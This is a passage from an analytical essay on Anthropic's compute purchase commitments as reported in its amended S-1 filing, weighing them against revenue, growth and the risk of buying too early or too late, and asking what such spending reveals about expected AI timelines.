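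People who doubt an executive's forecasts often look at what the company buys. After the first filing, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the company gave a figure of $895.4 billion on 2 November. These commitments look like a huge bet on powerful AI, and AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note for investors, has the details needed to judge how much of a bet they are.

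| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue from July to September 2026, multiplied by four | 68 |
| Payments due in the year from 30 September 2026 | 70 |
| Average yearly commitments until the end of 2030 | Up to 105 |
| All commitments, over about two decades | 895 |
| Part of the total that Anthropic can cancel or that depends on conditions | 214 |
| Yearly purchases in Amodei's example of how to go bankrupt | 1,000 |

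The payments due in the first year are about equal to Anthropic's revenue for that year if sales stopped growing. It couldn't spend all its revenue on computers, but by Mowshowitz's account it also had $131 billion before the share sale. Sales would have to grow by a little over half to cover the average annual commitment until 2030, and by somewhat more to cover its other expenses too. They had grown by 47% in the previous three months. Someone who expected AI to remain a good coding assistant and never become a "country of geniuses" could reasonably have signed the same contracts.

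Anthropic's fast growth makes the bankruptcy in Amodei's example a real danger. If revenue rises tenfold every year, a company that orders computers one year too early has a tenth of the income it planned for. Growth can also slow. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was 12 times that of a year earlier, but growth of 47% a quarter amounts to only about 4.6-fold a year. A company that had ordered computers for another tenfold rise would have about twice as many as it could pay for.

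Buying computing power too late is also expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching donations and to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead. Anthropic's earlier orders had apparently been too cautious for the demand that followed, even though its chief executive was naming dates that many people thought reckless when it placed them.

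Spending like this is evidence about expected revenue, which depends on more than expected AI progress. An executive who expects AGI in 2028 might still order few computers if they think businesses will take years to adopt it or competition will drive prices down. Another might expect no AGI before 2045 but order many computers because customers want coding tools now. Long contracts don't reveal which date an executive expects either, since the computers would be useful in both cases.

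How Anthropic divides its computing power between customers and research would reveal more about its expectations. Serving customers brings in money at once, but research experiments pay off only if they lead to better models. A company that expected to automate AI research within a year or two would have a strong reason to move computing power from customers to research, even if that reduced current sales.
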